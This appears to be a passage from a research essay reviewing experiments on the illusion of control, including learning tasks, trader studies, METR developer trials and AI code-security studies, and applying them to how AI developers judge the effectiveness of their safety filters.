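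A second experiment by Ng and colleagues suggests that people can know the correct rates and still misjudge cause. When both the light and the shocks occurred half the time, people learned both rates accurately but still rated the light as a cause. They apparently failed to combine the two rates into a judgment about cause. A safety report that gives failure rates with and without a filter might therefore mislead some readers unless it also gives the difference.

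Participants who report control when ΔP is zero may sometimes be reasoning correctly about a different comparison from the one the experimenter had in mind. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* discusses the pauses in button-and-light experiments, when nobody can press the button and the light never comes on. Suppose someone presses in 20 of 40 rounds, and the light comes on in 15 of the 20 rounds with a press and 15 of the 20 without. ΔP is zero. But if she also counts 40 pauses as times when she did not press, the light came on in only 15 of those 60 cases, or 25%, compared with 75% when she pressed. By that count ΔP is 50 percentage points, and she is right to report some control.

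### Are depressed people more accurate?

Alloy and Abramson's experiments became famous for another finding, that mildly depressed students judged their lack of control more accurately than other students did. Psychologists call this pattern depressive realism. If it were reliable, it would support the view that the illusion of control is part of a healthy tendency to think well of oneself.

The claim that depressed people are less prone to the illusion of control has not held up well. Dev, Moore and colleagues tested 246 online workers and 134 students with a similar task in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022) and found no evidence that depressive symptoms go with less illusion of control. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, the online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control.

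In Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, Alloy disputes that this was a direct replication. She objects that the new team repeated only the second of her four experiments, which had the least robust results, and screened people for depression before the day of the test. The team also asked for ratings throughout the task instead of only at the end, and found no illusion of control among people who were not depressed.

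Her last point matters more for developers than the dispute about mood, because it means that the illusion does not always appear. Repeated questions might have made participants pay more attention to what happened when they did not press, but nobody has shown that this is why the illusion was absent. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* reports a smaller experiment in which 28 clinically depressed people and 39 others had the illusion to a similar degree.

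Blanco and colleagues propose that the original pattern comes from how often people act rather than from wiser judgment. Among 49 students, those with more depressive symptoms pressed the space bar less often, so they produced fewer coincidences between their presses and the flashes. This difference in pressing accounted for their lower ratings of control.

### Early wins and late wins

The order of successes may matter as well as their number. In a 1975 experiment, Ellen Langer and Jane Roth asked people to predict 30 coin tosses and secretly arranged for everyone to be right 15 times. One group was right on seven of the first eight tosses, and another on only two. Afterwards, the people with early successes had a higher opinion of their ability to predict coin tosses than the others did.

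Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the experiment online with 289 people and found a smaller effect. Compared with people whose wins came late, those with early wins:

- rated their ability to predict the tosses about 6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100
- remembered about 1.5 more correct predictions out of 30
- expected about 6 more correct predictions in the next 100 tosses.

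The early winners did not expect to improve more with practice than other participants did. For all five questions, the evidence fell short of the threshold the team had set in advance, although a total score the team added afterwards favoured the early winners. FORRT's record of replications, in its entry *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, lists this attempt as successful and a second one by the same group as mixed.

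Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013), in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*, raise the more basic problem that Langer and Roth never asked people how much control they had. Someone who wins early may remember more wins just because the early ones stuck in her mind. Ejova and colleagues had 334 people play a football-themed gambling game with eight wins in 48 rounds, and asked whether skill, strategy or practice had produced the wins. People whose wins came late credited these more than people whose wins came early. The difference was small, but in the opposite direction from the one Langer and Roth found.

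A rising success rate can make people think they have learned how to win. Safety teams often see a similar pattern, because the failure rate falls as they find and fix failures. Unlike the players in the experiments, a safety team may have learned something. But the rate may also fall because the team keeps testing on questions where it has already fixed the failures. The experimental results conflict too much for us to predict whether early or late successes would mislead developers more.

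### An illusion without an inflated self-image

People might have an illusion of control because they think too highly of themselves, or because chance sometimes produces good evidence of control. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) tried to separate these explanations. In their experiment, 48 people moved a hidden hand in a circle while watching a dot circle on a screen. The dot followed the hand in half of the 300 trials and replayed a movement from an earlier trial in the rest.

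Participants said they controlled the dot in 88% of the trials in which they controlled it and in 36% of the trials in which they did not. They were more likely to mistakenly claim control when the replayed movement happened to match their own closely. Real control often produces imperfect matches too, so they could not always tell it from a replay.

Yon and colleagues then compared two mathematical models of these decisions. In one, people responded only to how well the movements matched. The other added a general leaning towards claiming control. The simpler model explained about two thirds of the variation in how strongly individuals leaned towards claiming control, and adding the general leaning hardly improved on this. In a separate simulation, people who responded only to the matches also claimed control too readily, but less so than the real participants. The results show that an illusion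 of control can arise without an inflated self-image. They don't rule out that self-image sometimes contributes, and judging control over a two-second hand movement is very different from judging a safety programme.

Matute and colleagues get a similar result from a simple learning algorithm, which shows that the result can arise without a motive to protect self-esteem. After every case, the algorithm adjusts its estimate of the link between a possible cause and an outcome to reduce its prediction errors. When the two are unrelated but each occurs 80% of the time, the algorithm at first overestimates the link, and it takes longer to correct this than when either is rare. With enough cases, its estimate falls towards zero.

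Chance can mislead a careful AI team in the same way. Suppose its filter lets through 2% of dangerous questions, and the team tests it on 1,000 such questions a week. The measured rate will usually be between about 1.1% and 2.9% by chance. If the team adjusts the filter every week and none of the adjustments has any effect, the measured rate will still drop after roughly half of them. Some drops will be large enough to look like the result of good work, even to people who are modest about their abilities.

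### How closely AI work resembles the task

Ordinary use of an AI model has the features that produce strong illusions in these experiments. Most conversations would go well without a safeguard, because most users never ask for anything dangerous. Developers keep their safeguards on nearly all the time because switching them off could cause harm. They therefore see a great many good outcomes with the safeguards on and very few cases, good or bad, with them off. They also tend to use several safeguards together, so they can't tell from a real improvement which one caused it.

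Anthropic's filters did not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months, which by accident provided cases without the safeguard. A search found no clearly concerning misuse in that period, and the record would probably have looked much the same with the filters on. But a comparison is informative only if the cases with and without the safeguard are otherwise alike, and contractors differ from the general public.

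Developers can address this in a way that most participants in the experiments cannot, by writing dangerous questions themselves and putting each one to the model twice, once with the filter on and once with it off. If the model refuses 190 of 200 questions with the filter and 120 without it, ΔP is 95% − 60%, or 35 percentage points. Such a test produces enough failures to measure, and it uses the same 200 questions in both conditions. Many developers run tests of this kind. They also keep written records and calculate rates, whereas participants usually have to rely on memory. Many also have scientific training, which gives some protection according to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*.

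Another difference is that safeguards often work. A participant who thinks Batatrim has any effect is wrong, but a developer who thinks a filter works may be right. People who do have influence also sometimes underestimate it. The experiments with a ΔP of zero can't show how far off a developer's estimate would be.

The experiments are thus a poor guide to how developers judge a filter after testing a model with and without it. They are more relevant to safeguards that nobody has tested this way, such as a review procedure that has been in force since a company's first release. They also apply to safeguards against the rarest and worst harms. A company that has never had a catastrophe knows only that none occurred with its safeguards in place, and it cannot responsibly run a dangerous model in public without them to see whether one would occur.

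## People with real but partial control

People in the lottery and box experiments had no influence on the outcome, and neither did most people in the learning tasks, but developers usually have some. When people have no control, any mistake in rating their control must be an overestimate. Experiments with zero control would therefore find an illusion of control even if people were just as likely to underestimate their control when they have a lot of it.

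### Weak control and strong control

*Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) reports three studies that included people with a great deal of control. In one task, which the blogger Jason Collins describes in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2016), people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the researchers varied how often the click worked.

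| Share of clicks that worked | How people rated their control |
|---|---|
| 0% | Too high |
| 15% | Too high |
| 85% | Too low |
| 100% | About right |

Gino and colleagues concluded that people have no general tendency to overrate their control. People estimate it imperfectly, and psychologists had mostly studied situations in which those estimates come out too high.

The data behind this paper warrant more caution than most. A Harvard Business School investigation concluded in 2023 that Francesca Gino, the first author, had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies this. On the Many Co-Authors page for *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, where Gino's co-authors can disclose who handled the data, Don Moore states that Gino handled all the data files and that he never had access to the raw data. The remaining author, Zachariah Sharek, has provided no information.

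Moore has since completed a preregistered direct replication of Study 2 and reports that the results "largely replicate" the original. In his statement, he gives no figures and mentions no replication of the other two studies. He also has a stake in the result, although preregistration limits how far that could affect it. Given the replication, it is reasonable to accept the direction of the errors, but not to rely on the size of any error in the original paper. There is also a theoretical reason to expect the pattern, which doesn't depend on Gino's data.

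### Why imperfect estimates go wrong in both directions

The theory is the weighted average from Moore and Healy, which combines what a person expected with what she observed. For control, with the expectation called the prior, it reads:

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × prior

The weight w is larger when the evidence is more reliable.

Suppose a woman expects to have 50% control and gives her experience a weight of 0.6. If her true control is 10%, her estimate will average 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%. If her true control is 90%, it will average 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. She is 16 points too high in the first case and 16 points too low in the second. In general, when the evidence is right on average,

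average error = (1 − w) × (prior − true control)

She therefore overrates any control that is weaker than she expected and underrates any that is stronger.

The weight w grows with experience. If her prior counts as much as k clicks, then w = n/(n + k) after n clicks. With k = 8, w is 0.6 after 12 clicks, the value used above. After 72 clicks it is 0.9, and her estimates average 14% and 86%.

The formula does not fit the 100% row of the table unless w varies. With a weight of 0.6, people whose clicks always worked would have estimated their control at 80%, but their estimates were accurate. Perhaps clicks that always work are such clear evidence that people drop their prior within seconds.

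People can make the same pattern of errors without using a prior. *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, a paper on why people seem too hopeful about their own future, points out that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Random errors about a probability near 0 are therefore mostly overestimates, which move the average estimate towards the middle of the scale. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes the more general point that estimates will be too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top whenever they are imperfectly correlated with the truth.

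The theory predicts that staff at an AI company will overrate the weakest safeguards and underrate the strongest, so they will see too little difference between them. If one filter stops 10% of dangerous questions and another stops 90%, staff who estimate 26% and 74% will see a gap of 48 points instead of 80. A manager who relies on those estimates may not think the better filter is worth its price.

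But the level of control at which people switch from overrating it to underrating it depends on how much they expected to have, and developers may not start from 50%. A team whose earlier safeguards worked well might start from 80%.

| True effect of the safeguard | Estimate with a prior of 50% | Estimate with a prior of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 90% | 74% | 86% |

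With the higher prior, the team overrates all but its best safeguards. Predicting whether developers will be overconfident therefore requires knowing how effective they expect their safeguards to be before they see any evidence, and whether the safeguards are that effective.

Estimates of harm can also err in the opposite direction. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* notes that people tend to overestimate how common rare events are, for the reason just given. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a developer who starts with an estimate of 10% and gives the evidence a weight of 0.6 will arrive at 4.6%. She could therefore overestimate how well a weak filter works and still exaggerate the danger of the model behind it.

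A team that believes it lags behind the industry may still be overrating its own work. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites work by Moore and Small, who found that people overestimate their performance on hard tasks but also think they did worse than others. The formula can explain this, because people know less about others than about themselves. Suppose two companies each have a filter that stops 10% of attacks. A team at one of them has a prior of 50% for both filters, and gives a weight of 0.6 to the evidence on its own filter and 0.3 to the scant evidence on its rival's. It will estimate that its own filter stops 26% of attacks and its rival's stops 38%.

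### Is a high prior reasonable?

Some psychologists argue that the illusion of control is a rational inference from past experience. Practice and effort usually do improve results, so it makes sense to expect some control in a new situation that resembles a task of skill. The expectation is wrong only because an experimenter has built a game where skill is useless. On this Bayesian reading, the features that Langer added to games of chance are evidence that skill matters, and they raise people's prior expectation of control. But this reading has trouble explaining why the large experiments found that the act of choosing does not raise people's estimates, since choosing usually helps in ordinary life too.

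A second argument is that someone who wrongly thinks she has no control gives up on things she could have changed, which is often worse than wasting some effort. Collins therefore suggests that people may do better to err on the side of believing they can get things done.

*Optimal Illusion of Control and Related Perception Biases* (Gossner and Steiner, 2016) turns this argument into a mathematical model. A person faces many different decisions and cannot keep in mind the exact probability that her choices matter. A mistaken probability harms her only if it makes her choose a different option. When her choices matter more, the options usually differ more in value, so a small mistake is less likely to change which one looks best. Overestimating her control therefore does less harm on average than underestimating it by the same amount. If she cannot avoid errors altogether, she does best if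 she tends to overestimate her control.

The result depends on details of the model. Gossner and Steiner note that related work by Steiner and Stewart supports the opposite bias, overrating small probabilities, because in that work the uncertain probability affects only one of the options.

The model is also a poor guide to what is best for AI safety, because it averages over many decisions and counts only the consequences for the person who decides. A company that underrates a filter may delay a release or add an unnecessary second safeguard. If it overrates the filter, it may release a model that helps someone kill people, and most of that harm falls on others. A tendency to overrate one's control might have served people well in ordinary life and still be dangerous in decisions about AI safety.

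Some of the illusion may not be rational. Czupryna, Kubińska and Markiewicz (2018), in *Can Conjugate Prior Probability Explain the Illusion of Control?*, report that prior assumptions and biased processing of the evidence can both contribute at once. They attribute the biased processing to emotional engagement. *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting* also reports a lopsided response to evidence. Participants had to work out whether they or someone else controlled the outcome. Those with a stronger reward-driven bias towards overestimating their control more often claimed control that the other person had (a correlation of 0.39).

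Researchers could look for the same difference in AI companies by giving a safety team and a group of outsiders the same series of test results. If the team is more confident only because it started from a higher prior, the two groups' confidence should converge as results come in. If the team counts successes more heavily than failures, a gap should remain no matter how long the series is.

### Traders

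Stock and bond traders are a better comparison for developers than lottery players, because both skill and the market affect a trader's results. Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and three colleagues measured the illusion of control in 107 people at four investment banks for *Trading on illusions* (2003). According to Alpha Architect (2014), an investment website, 52 were traders, 40 were managers of traders and 15 were senior managers.

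The blog post *Illusion of Control* quotes the Bloomberg columnist Mark Gilbert's description of one test. Each participant watched a line on a chart move up or down every half-second for 50 seconds. The researchers said that pressing the Z, X or C key might affect the line, though the keys did nothing. Afterwards, participants rated how much their typing had influenced the line. Some realised that the chart was fixed in advance, while others were convinced they had full control.

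People who claimed more influence over the chart earned less, and their managers rated their performance lower. With 107 people, a simple correlation of about 0.19 is enough to be statistically significant by the usual test, and it would account for about 4% of the differences in pay. The result could therefore be significant even if the effect were small, though the true effect may be larger.

The study also cannot show that the illusion caused the lower pay. Traders who do badly for other reasons may take comfort in feeling in control, or a third trait may cause both the illusion and the lower pay. To test for causation, researchers would have to change people's beliefs about control and see whether their trading improved. Comparing bank staff with one another cannot show that trading encourages the illusion either, because that would require a similar group of people who do not trade.

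The formula for noisy estimates also implies that the trader who overrates her control more on the useless keys may be no more wrong at work. Suppose two traders each give their experience a weight of 0.6, but one has a prior of 70% and the other a prior of 30%. On the useless keys they will report 28% and 12% control. If each has 50% control over her trading results, they will estimate it at 58% and 42%. The first looks far more deluded on the chart, but at work both are wrong by 8 points, the first too high and the second too low. The lower pay of people like the first trader makes sense if traders have less control than most of them expect, or if overrating control loses more money in that job than underrating it.

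In the passage Gilbert quotes from the paper, the researchers linked the illusion of control to lower pay and lower desk profits but not to poorer risk management, analytical ability or people skills. Of these skills, risk management is closest to what AI safety staff do. If the managers rated it accurately, a trader could claim control over a meaningless chart and still handle risk as competently as her colleagues. But a trader's risk management may be hard to rate until a large loss exposes it, so the lack of a link with the ratings is weak evidence that traders with the illusion manage risk as well as others.

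*Noise trading and the management of operational risk* (Willman, Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues, 2006) describes working conditions that would make it hard for traders to learn how much control they have. Traders develop intuition by trial and error, and often the only way to test a new idea is to make the trade. They can simulate trades on a computer, but the results depend partly on their own assumptions. The paper also discusses a theory by Dow and Gorton that traders find it hard to justify "actively doing nothing" to the people whose money they manage. A trader in that position trades often and seldom sees what would have happened had she stayed out of the market, a comparison she needs to judge how much control she has.

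AI safety staff probably face similar pressure. After a worrying test result, a team that adds a filter has something to show its managers, unlike a team that waits for more data. If the next test goes better, the filter gets the credit, even if the first result was bad luck.

Willman and colleagues do not think all this trading is irrational, because a trade that makes no money may still bring information or build a relationship with another bank. They also criticise the habit in behavioural finance of finding a market anomaly and then picking a convenient bias to explain it. The same habit would make it easy to diagnose AI companies with the illusion of control, since anyone who starts with a failed safeguard and looks for a bias that could explain it will nearly always find one.

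### Founders, project managers and drivers

*The costs and benefits of positive illusions* (Makridakis and Moleskis, 2015) tries to quantify the costs of such illusions in five fields, including new firms. The best-known study of the illusion of control in founders, *Cognitive Biases, Risk Perception, and Venture Formation* (Simon, Houghton and Aquino, 2000), tested 191 business students rather than founders, using a case study about a possible new company. Students who scored higher on a measure of the illusion of control saw less risk in the venture, and those who saw less risk were more willing to start it. The link between a feeling of control and a judgment of risk is the part that matters for developers. But the company was hypothetical, so the students' answers could not affect its success, and the correlation does not show that the feeling of control came first.

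*Attention-Shaping Tools, Expertise, and Perceived Control in IT Project Risk Assessment* (Du, Keil and colleagues, 2007) describes a role-playing exercise in which people assessed a software project, a setting closer to AI development. Here too, those who perceived more control saw less risk. They need not have been mistaken, because a manager who can move the deadline or hire more engineers does face a smaller risk of failure than one who can't. To find an illusion, researchers would have to compare how much a manager's powers reduce the risk with how much she thinks they do.

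Research on drivers comes closer to separating control from general optimism. In *It Won't Happen to Me*, Frank McKenna (1993) asked people how their chance of an accident compared with that of an average person. They rated their own chance as lower when they imagined themselves driving but not when they imagined being a passenger. People who simply believed they were lucky should have expected the same luck as passengers, so the difference suggests that their belief depended on driving.

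However, a group's average rating can look optimistic even if nobody in it is wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers are careful and have a 1% chance of a crash this year, and ten are reckless and have an 11% chance. The average is 2%. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the careful drivers correctly answer −1 and the reckless ones correctly answer +3. The mean rating is −0.6, so the group seems to believe it is safer than average. When the same people rate their risk as passengers, knowing nothing about the driver, they all answer 0.

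According to *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, artefacts of this kind grow stronger when people know more about how they differ from the average. Drivers know a good deal about their own driving, so part of McKenna's pattern could arise without any illusion. Developers' ratings of their own company against its rivals have the same problem. Absolute estimates, such as the chance of a serious incident within a year, avoid this problem, and researchers can later check them against events.

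### Does expertise correct the error?

In the formula, w rises with every case a person sees, so a trader with thousands of trades should know her influence better than a novice does. There is little direct evidence of this. Open University's *Improved decision-making for traders and private investors in financial markets* summarises a study that measured traders' heartbeats as they worked. More experienced traders showed more of a rapid variation in heart rate that the researchers treat as a sign of well-regulated emotions. The summary also attributes the illusion of control to avoiding unpleasant emotions. Experience might therefore weaken the illusion, but the study did not measure beliefs about control.

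Paying close attention to the evidence does not reliably protect people from the illusion of control either. In the hidden-hand experiment by Yon and colleagues, people whose answers depended more on how well the dot matched their movements had a stronger illusion of control (a correlation of about 0.59). They were using the right kind of evidence, but some of it was misleading by chance.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) argued that experts can develop reliable intuitions only if their field is regular enough to be predictable and they can learn its regularities from prompt, clear feedback. To judge their own control, people also need to see what happens when they act differently. A doctor who gives every patient the same drug could go thirty years without that comparison, even if she promptly learns who recovered.

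Plentiful feedback can also be misleading. Suppose a filter receives 100 dangerous questions and stops 80. If the team hears about only five of the 20 that get through, it will count 80 successes and five failures and conclude that the filter works 94% of the time, which is 14 points too high. More cases will not correct this figure but will make the team trust it more, so an experienced team would be more certain than a new one but no more accurate.

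Profits can similarly mislead traders. Willman and colleagues cite a theory that traders with false beliefs take extra risks and may therefore earn higher returns than rational traders. A trader who learns only from her returns could then hold her false belief more firmly.

### Feedback on rare and delayed harms

AI developers get excellent feedback on some of their work. In an afternoon, a team can test a model on thousands of dangerous questions, with and without a filter, and compare which ones it answers. The results soon outweigh the team's prior beliefs about the filter's effect, so overconfidence should be small as long as the test is fair.

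Serious attacks on a deployed model are much rarer than common questions, and feedback on those questions can make judgments about attacks worse. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the questions in a company's tests but only 40% of attempts by skilled attackers. After seeing 3,000 test questions, the team reasonably expects the filter to stop 95% of attacks too, and gives this expectation as much weight as twelve real attacks. If three real attacks then occur, they get a weight of 3/(3 + 12) = 0.2, so the team's new estimate will average 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 95% = 84%. This is 44 points too high because the team has so much good evidence about ordinary questions.

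The record may contain no catastrophes. If a company has released 20 models without one, the chance of a catastrophe per release could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This assumes that all the releases were equally risky, but newer models are usually more capable than older ones. A driver has a similar problem, since she may go decades without a crash whether she drives well or badly. An insurer, however, can learn from thousands of drivers like her.

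Some harms would also take a long time to come to light. Someone who gets a model's help with building a biological weapon might need many months to finish it, and investigators might never connect the attack with the model. Until someone makes that connection, the company's records, if it has any of the conversation, will count it as one that went well. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, where logging was off for eleven months, no reviewer could have noticed such a conversation at the time. If an attack does reveal the failure a year later, the company may already have replaced both the model and its filters, and its staff could easily believe the lesson applies only to the old ones.

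## Experiments with people who use and configure AI systems

Programmers who work with AI assistants resemble AI developers more closely than traders do. They have technical skills, they choose when to use the tool, and researchers can measure how it affects their work. But they use AI rather than build it, and most of the experiments measured how fast they worked or how secure their code was, not how much control they had.

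### Believed and measured time savings

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most used a code editor with a built-in AI model.

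The table converts the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The measured slowdown of 19% has a wide confidence interval, from 2% to 39%. Even at the low end, the programmers' belief that they had saved 20% of their time was wrong by 22 percentage points. The slowdown itself matters less here because it concerns older models and projects that the programmers knew unusually well. The trial measured performance, but the programmers' error fits the broader definition of the illusion of control because they overestimated the benefit of their decision to use a tool.

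The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long, but they did not know how AI affected the length. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Each programmer completed only about 15 tasks, which could take anything from minutes to hours, and nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had little basis for detecting a 20% difference.

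The weighted average from the previous section gives an idea of how little they learned. They started from an expected change of −24%, the measured change was +19%, and they ended at −20%. If they combined expectation and evidence as the formula describes, the evidence had a weight of about 0.09:

0.09 × 19% + 0.91 × (−24%) ≈ −20%

Giving their experience a low weight is reasonable if they found it hard to interpret. They may also have discounted the slow tasks, or mistaken ease for speed, since some said that AI made the work take less effort. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

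People seem to make this error even when they are not personally involved. The 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, did none of the tasks and could earn money for an accurate forecast, yet their forecasts were further off than the programmers'. If many people in the field shared high expectations of AI, that would explain both groups' mistakes.

The programmers' optimism about the AI may also have affected how much they used it. They could leave it off, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, but they used it on most tasks where it was allowed. Becker and colleagues list this optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown.

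### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were often missing from the data. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

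METR's account of this trial does not report how much time the programmers believed AI saved them on average, so it does not show whether the gap between believed and measured savings has closed. That gap could close without anyone's judgment improving. If AI now saves the returning programmers 18% of their time, a programmer who has believed since early 2025 that it saves 20% is now nearly right only because the tools improved.

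The refusals also show how people can lose the cases they need for comparison. A programmer who is convinced that AI helps stops working without it, so she gets no new cases that could prove her wrong. One participant compared going back to the old way with crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Safety teams that never switch their safeguards off also get no new cases to compare against.

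METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the refusals by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This compares the two models fairly, but it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. Similarly, a safety team that tests each new filter only against the previous one will learn which is better, but not how much harm either prevents.

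People who feel that AI helps them may also be thinking of something other than time. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, because people may take on different tasks when they have it. A researcher might, for example, build an interactive display of her data that she would not have attempted before, and she could be right that AI made her work more valuable even if it saved her no time. A general impression that AI is useful is therefore a poor guide to any particular effect. Participants in the 2025 trial were still mistaken, though, because they were asked about time.

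### Insecure code that its authors think is safe

Judging whether code is secure is closer to a safety judgment, because a program can work correctly and still let an attacker in. In the best-known experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, a set of security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three of the participants could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and the other 14 could not. On four of the five tasks analyzed, a smaller share of the people with the assistant wrote secure code.

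| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Keep a program from opening files outside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results on the fifth task, in C, were mixed. Each person in the group without AI counts for seven percentage points, so these differences are uncertain. When the researchers pooled all five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the effect of the assistant just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

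The participants also rated the security of their own answers. On every task, people with the assistant gave higher ratings on average, although their code was often less secure. Perry and colleagues highlight the encryption task, where people who wrote insecure code rated its security at 3.5 on average if they had the assistant and 2.0 if they did not. But only two people without the assistant wrote insecure encryption code, so the pattern across all tasks is better evidence than this comparison.

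One participant's session suggests how such confidence can arise. The assistant produced code that was insecure and failed to run because a line was missing. The participant used the error message to work out the missing line, wrote tests to check that the program worked, and submitted it. The tests gave good feedback on whether the code worked but didn't check its security.

Some participants also configured the assistant by changing its "temperature", a setting for how varied its answers are. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who did not, and those who changed it also gave insecure answers less often on three other tasks. Participants who felt more in control after changing the setting may therefore have been justified, but this is only a correlation, and more skilled programmers may have been more likely to change it.

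Two newer experiments differ from the earlier ones on how AI affects security. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional programmers did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server, and the other was to let an application read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. On the Gmail task, Copilot raised the share of programmers whose code worked from 45% to 91%. No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the programmers knew the researchers would check.

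After each task, the programmers said whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed after only 8 of 44 tasks without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it. This difference was not significant, so the experiment does not show that Copilot made people more confident, but most of them overrated the security of their code with or without it.

The standard was strict, since one omission made a solution insecure, and some programmers may have meant only that their code was secure enough for a short exercise. Because no solution met the standard, the experiment cannot show whether programmers would have recognised secure code they had written.

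Few of the programmers looked for problems, and only two deliberately raised security with Copilot in their own words. One of these asked it to review the finished code and received several recommendations, but stopped without acting on them. When Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot to improve the programmers' code, it corrected 13 of 14 cases where the connection might use an outdated security standard. However, it fixed fewer than half of the cases where the code did not check the server's name, and missed several flaws in the Gmail task. Asking for a review would have helped, but the code could still have been unsafe even if Copilot had reported no problems.

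In the other experiment, 159 programmers built a small website either with Google's Gemini or without AI. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, scored each working solution from 0 to 5 for security. The average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version of Gemini and 2.26 with the paid one, and the differences were not significant. Programmers who reported more confidence in their ability to develop secure software in a questionnaire did not write significantly more secure code. More experienced programmers did, though experience explained only a little of the variation.

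These two experiments therefore did not support the early warning that AI makes code less secure, and all three experiments used models far behind current ones. Professional programmers also overrated their code's security, but this no longer looks like an effect of AI. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which combines interviews with observation of 15 professional engineers, describes assistants as producing plausible code with security gaps unless the user asks for protection. All the engineers used AI, so this research can't show how they would have judged code they wrote alone.

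AI developers can make the same mistake if they judge a model by how well it works, because good answers to ordinary users are weak evidence of how well it would withstand skilled attackers.

### Settings that do nothing

Research on social media settings measures the feeling of control directly. In 2018, Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that was supposed to make their Twitter feed show more or less popular posts. In one version, the slider only shuffled the posts. People with this dummy slider were still about one point more satisfied with their feed, on a seven-point scale, than people with no slider.

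Vaccaro and four other researchers tested the effect again with 762 people from across the United States, who browsed a feed for a minute. Their paper, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the dummy slider raised satisfaction by only 0.13 points on the same scale. Further experiments with 123 Twitter users followed the original method more closely and also found a small effect.

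One reason is that only 64 of the 226 people who had the dummy slider used it. Just having a slider on the screen did not appear to make people feel more in control. For those who used it, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. People chose whether to use the slider, so other differences between those who did and those who didn't could explain part of the increase. The researchers tried to correct for this by asking beforehand how much control people thought they had over events in their own lives.

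The slider that actually sorted posts by popularity raised people's feeling of control no more than the dummy slider did. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects were equal, but they provide no evidence that people could feel the difference.

The participants only used a feed, and nothing serious depended on the slider. An AI engineer who adjusts a filter can test whether it now blocks more dangerous answers, but before she does, she may see the model's answers change and take this as a sign that the adjustment worked. The experiments suggest that this effect exists but is small, at least after a minute's use.

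Hsu and colleagues also review experiments in which people solved puzzles while believing that an AI was adapting the difficulty to them. There was no AI, but participants thought it had improved their performance. They had no settings to adjust, so believing that an AI was helping was enough to create this impression. The same belief could have contributed to the imagined time savings in METR's trial.

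### Algorithms that people may adjust

A little control over a tool can also make people more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three studies in which people made forecasts for money, using either their own judgment or an expert-built algorithm that sometimes made mistakes. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

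These studies measured people's choices and how accurate their forecasts were, not how much influence people thought they had. Like the choices in Langer's lottery ticket study, these choices have several possible explanations. A person may overrate her corrections, or she may just want to be able to fix an obvious mistake.

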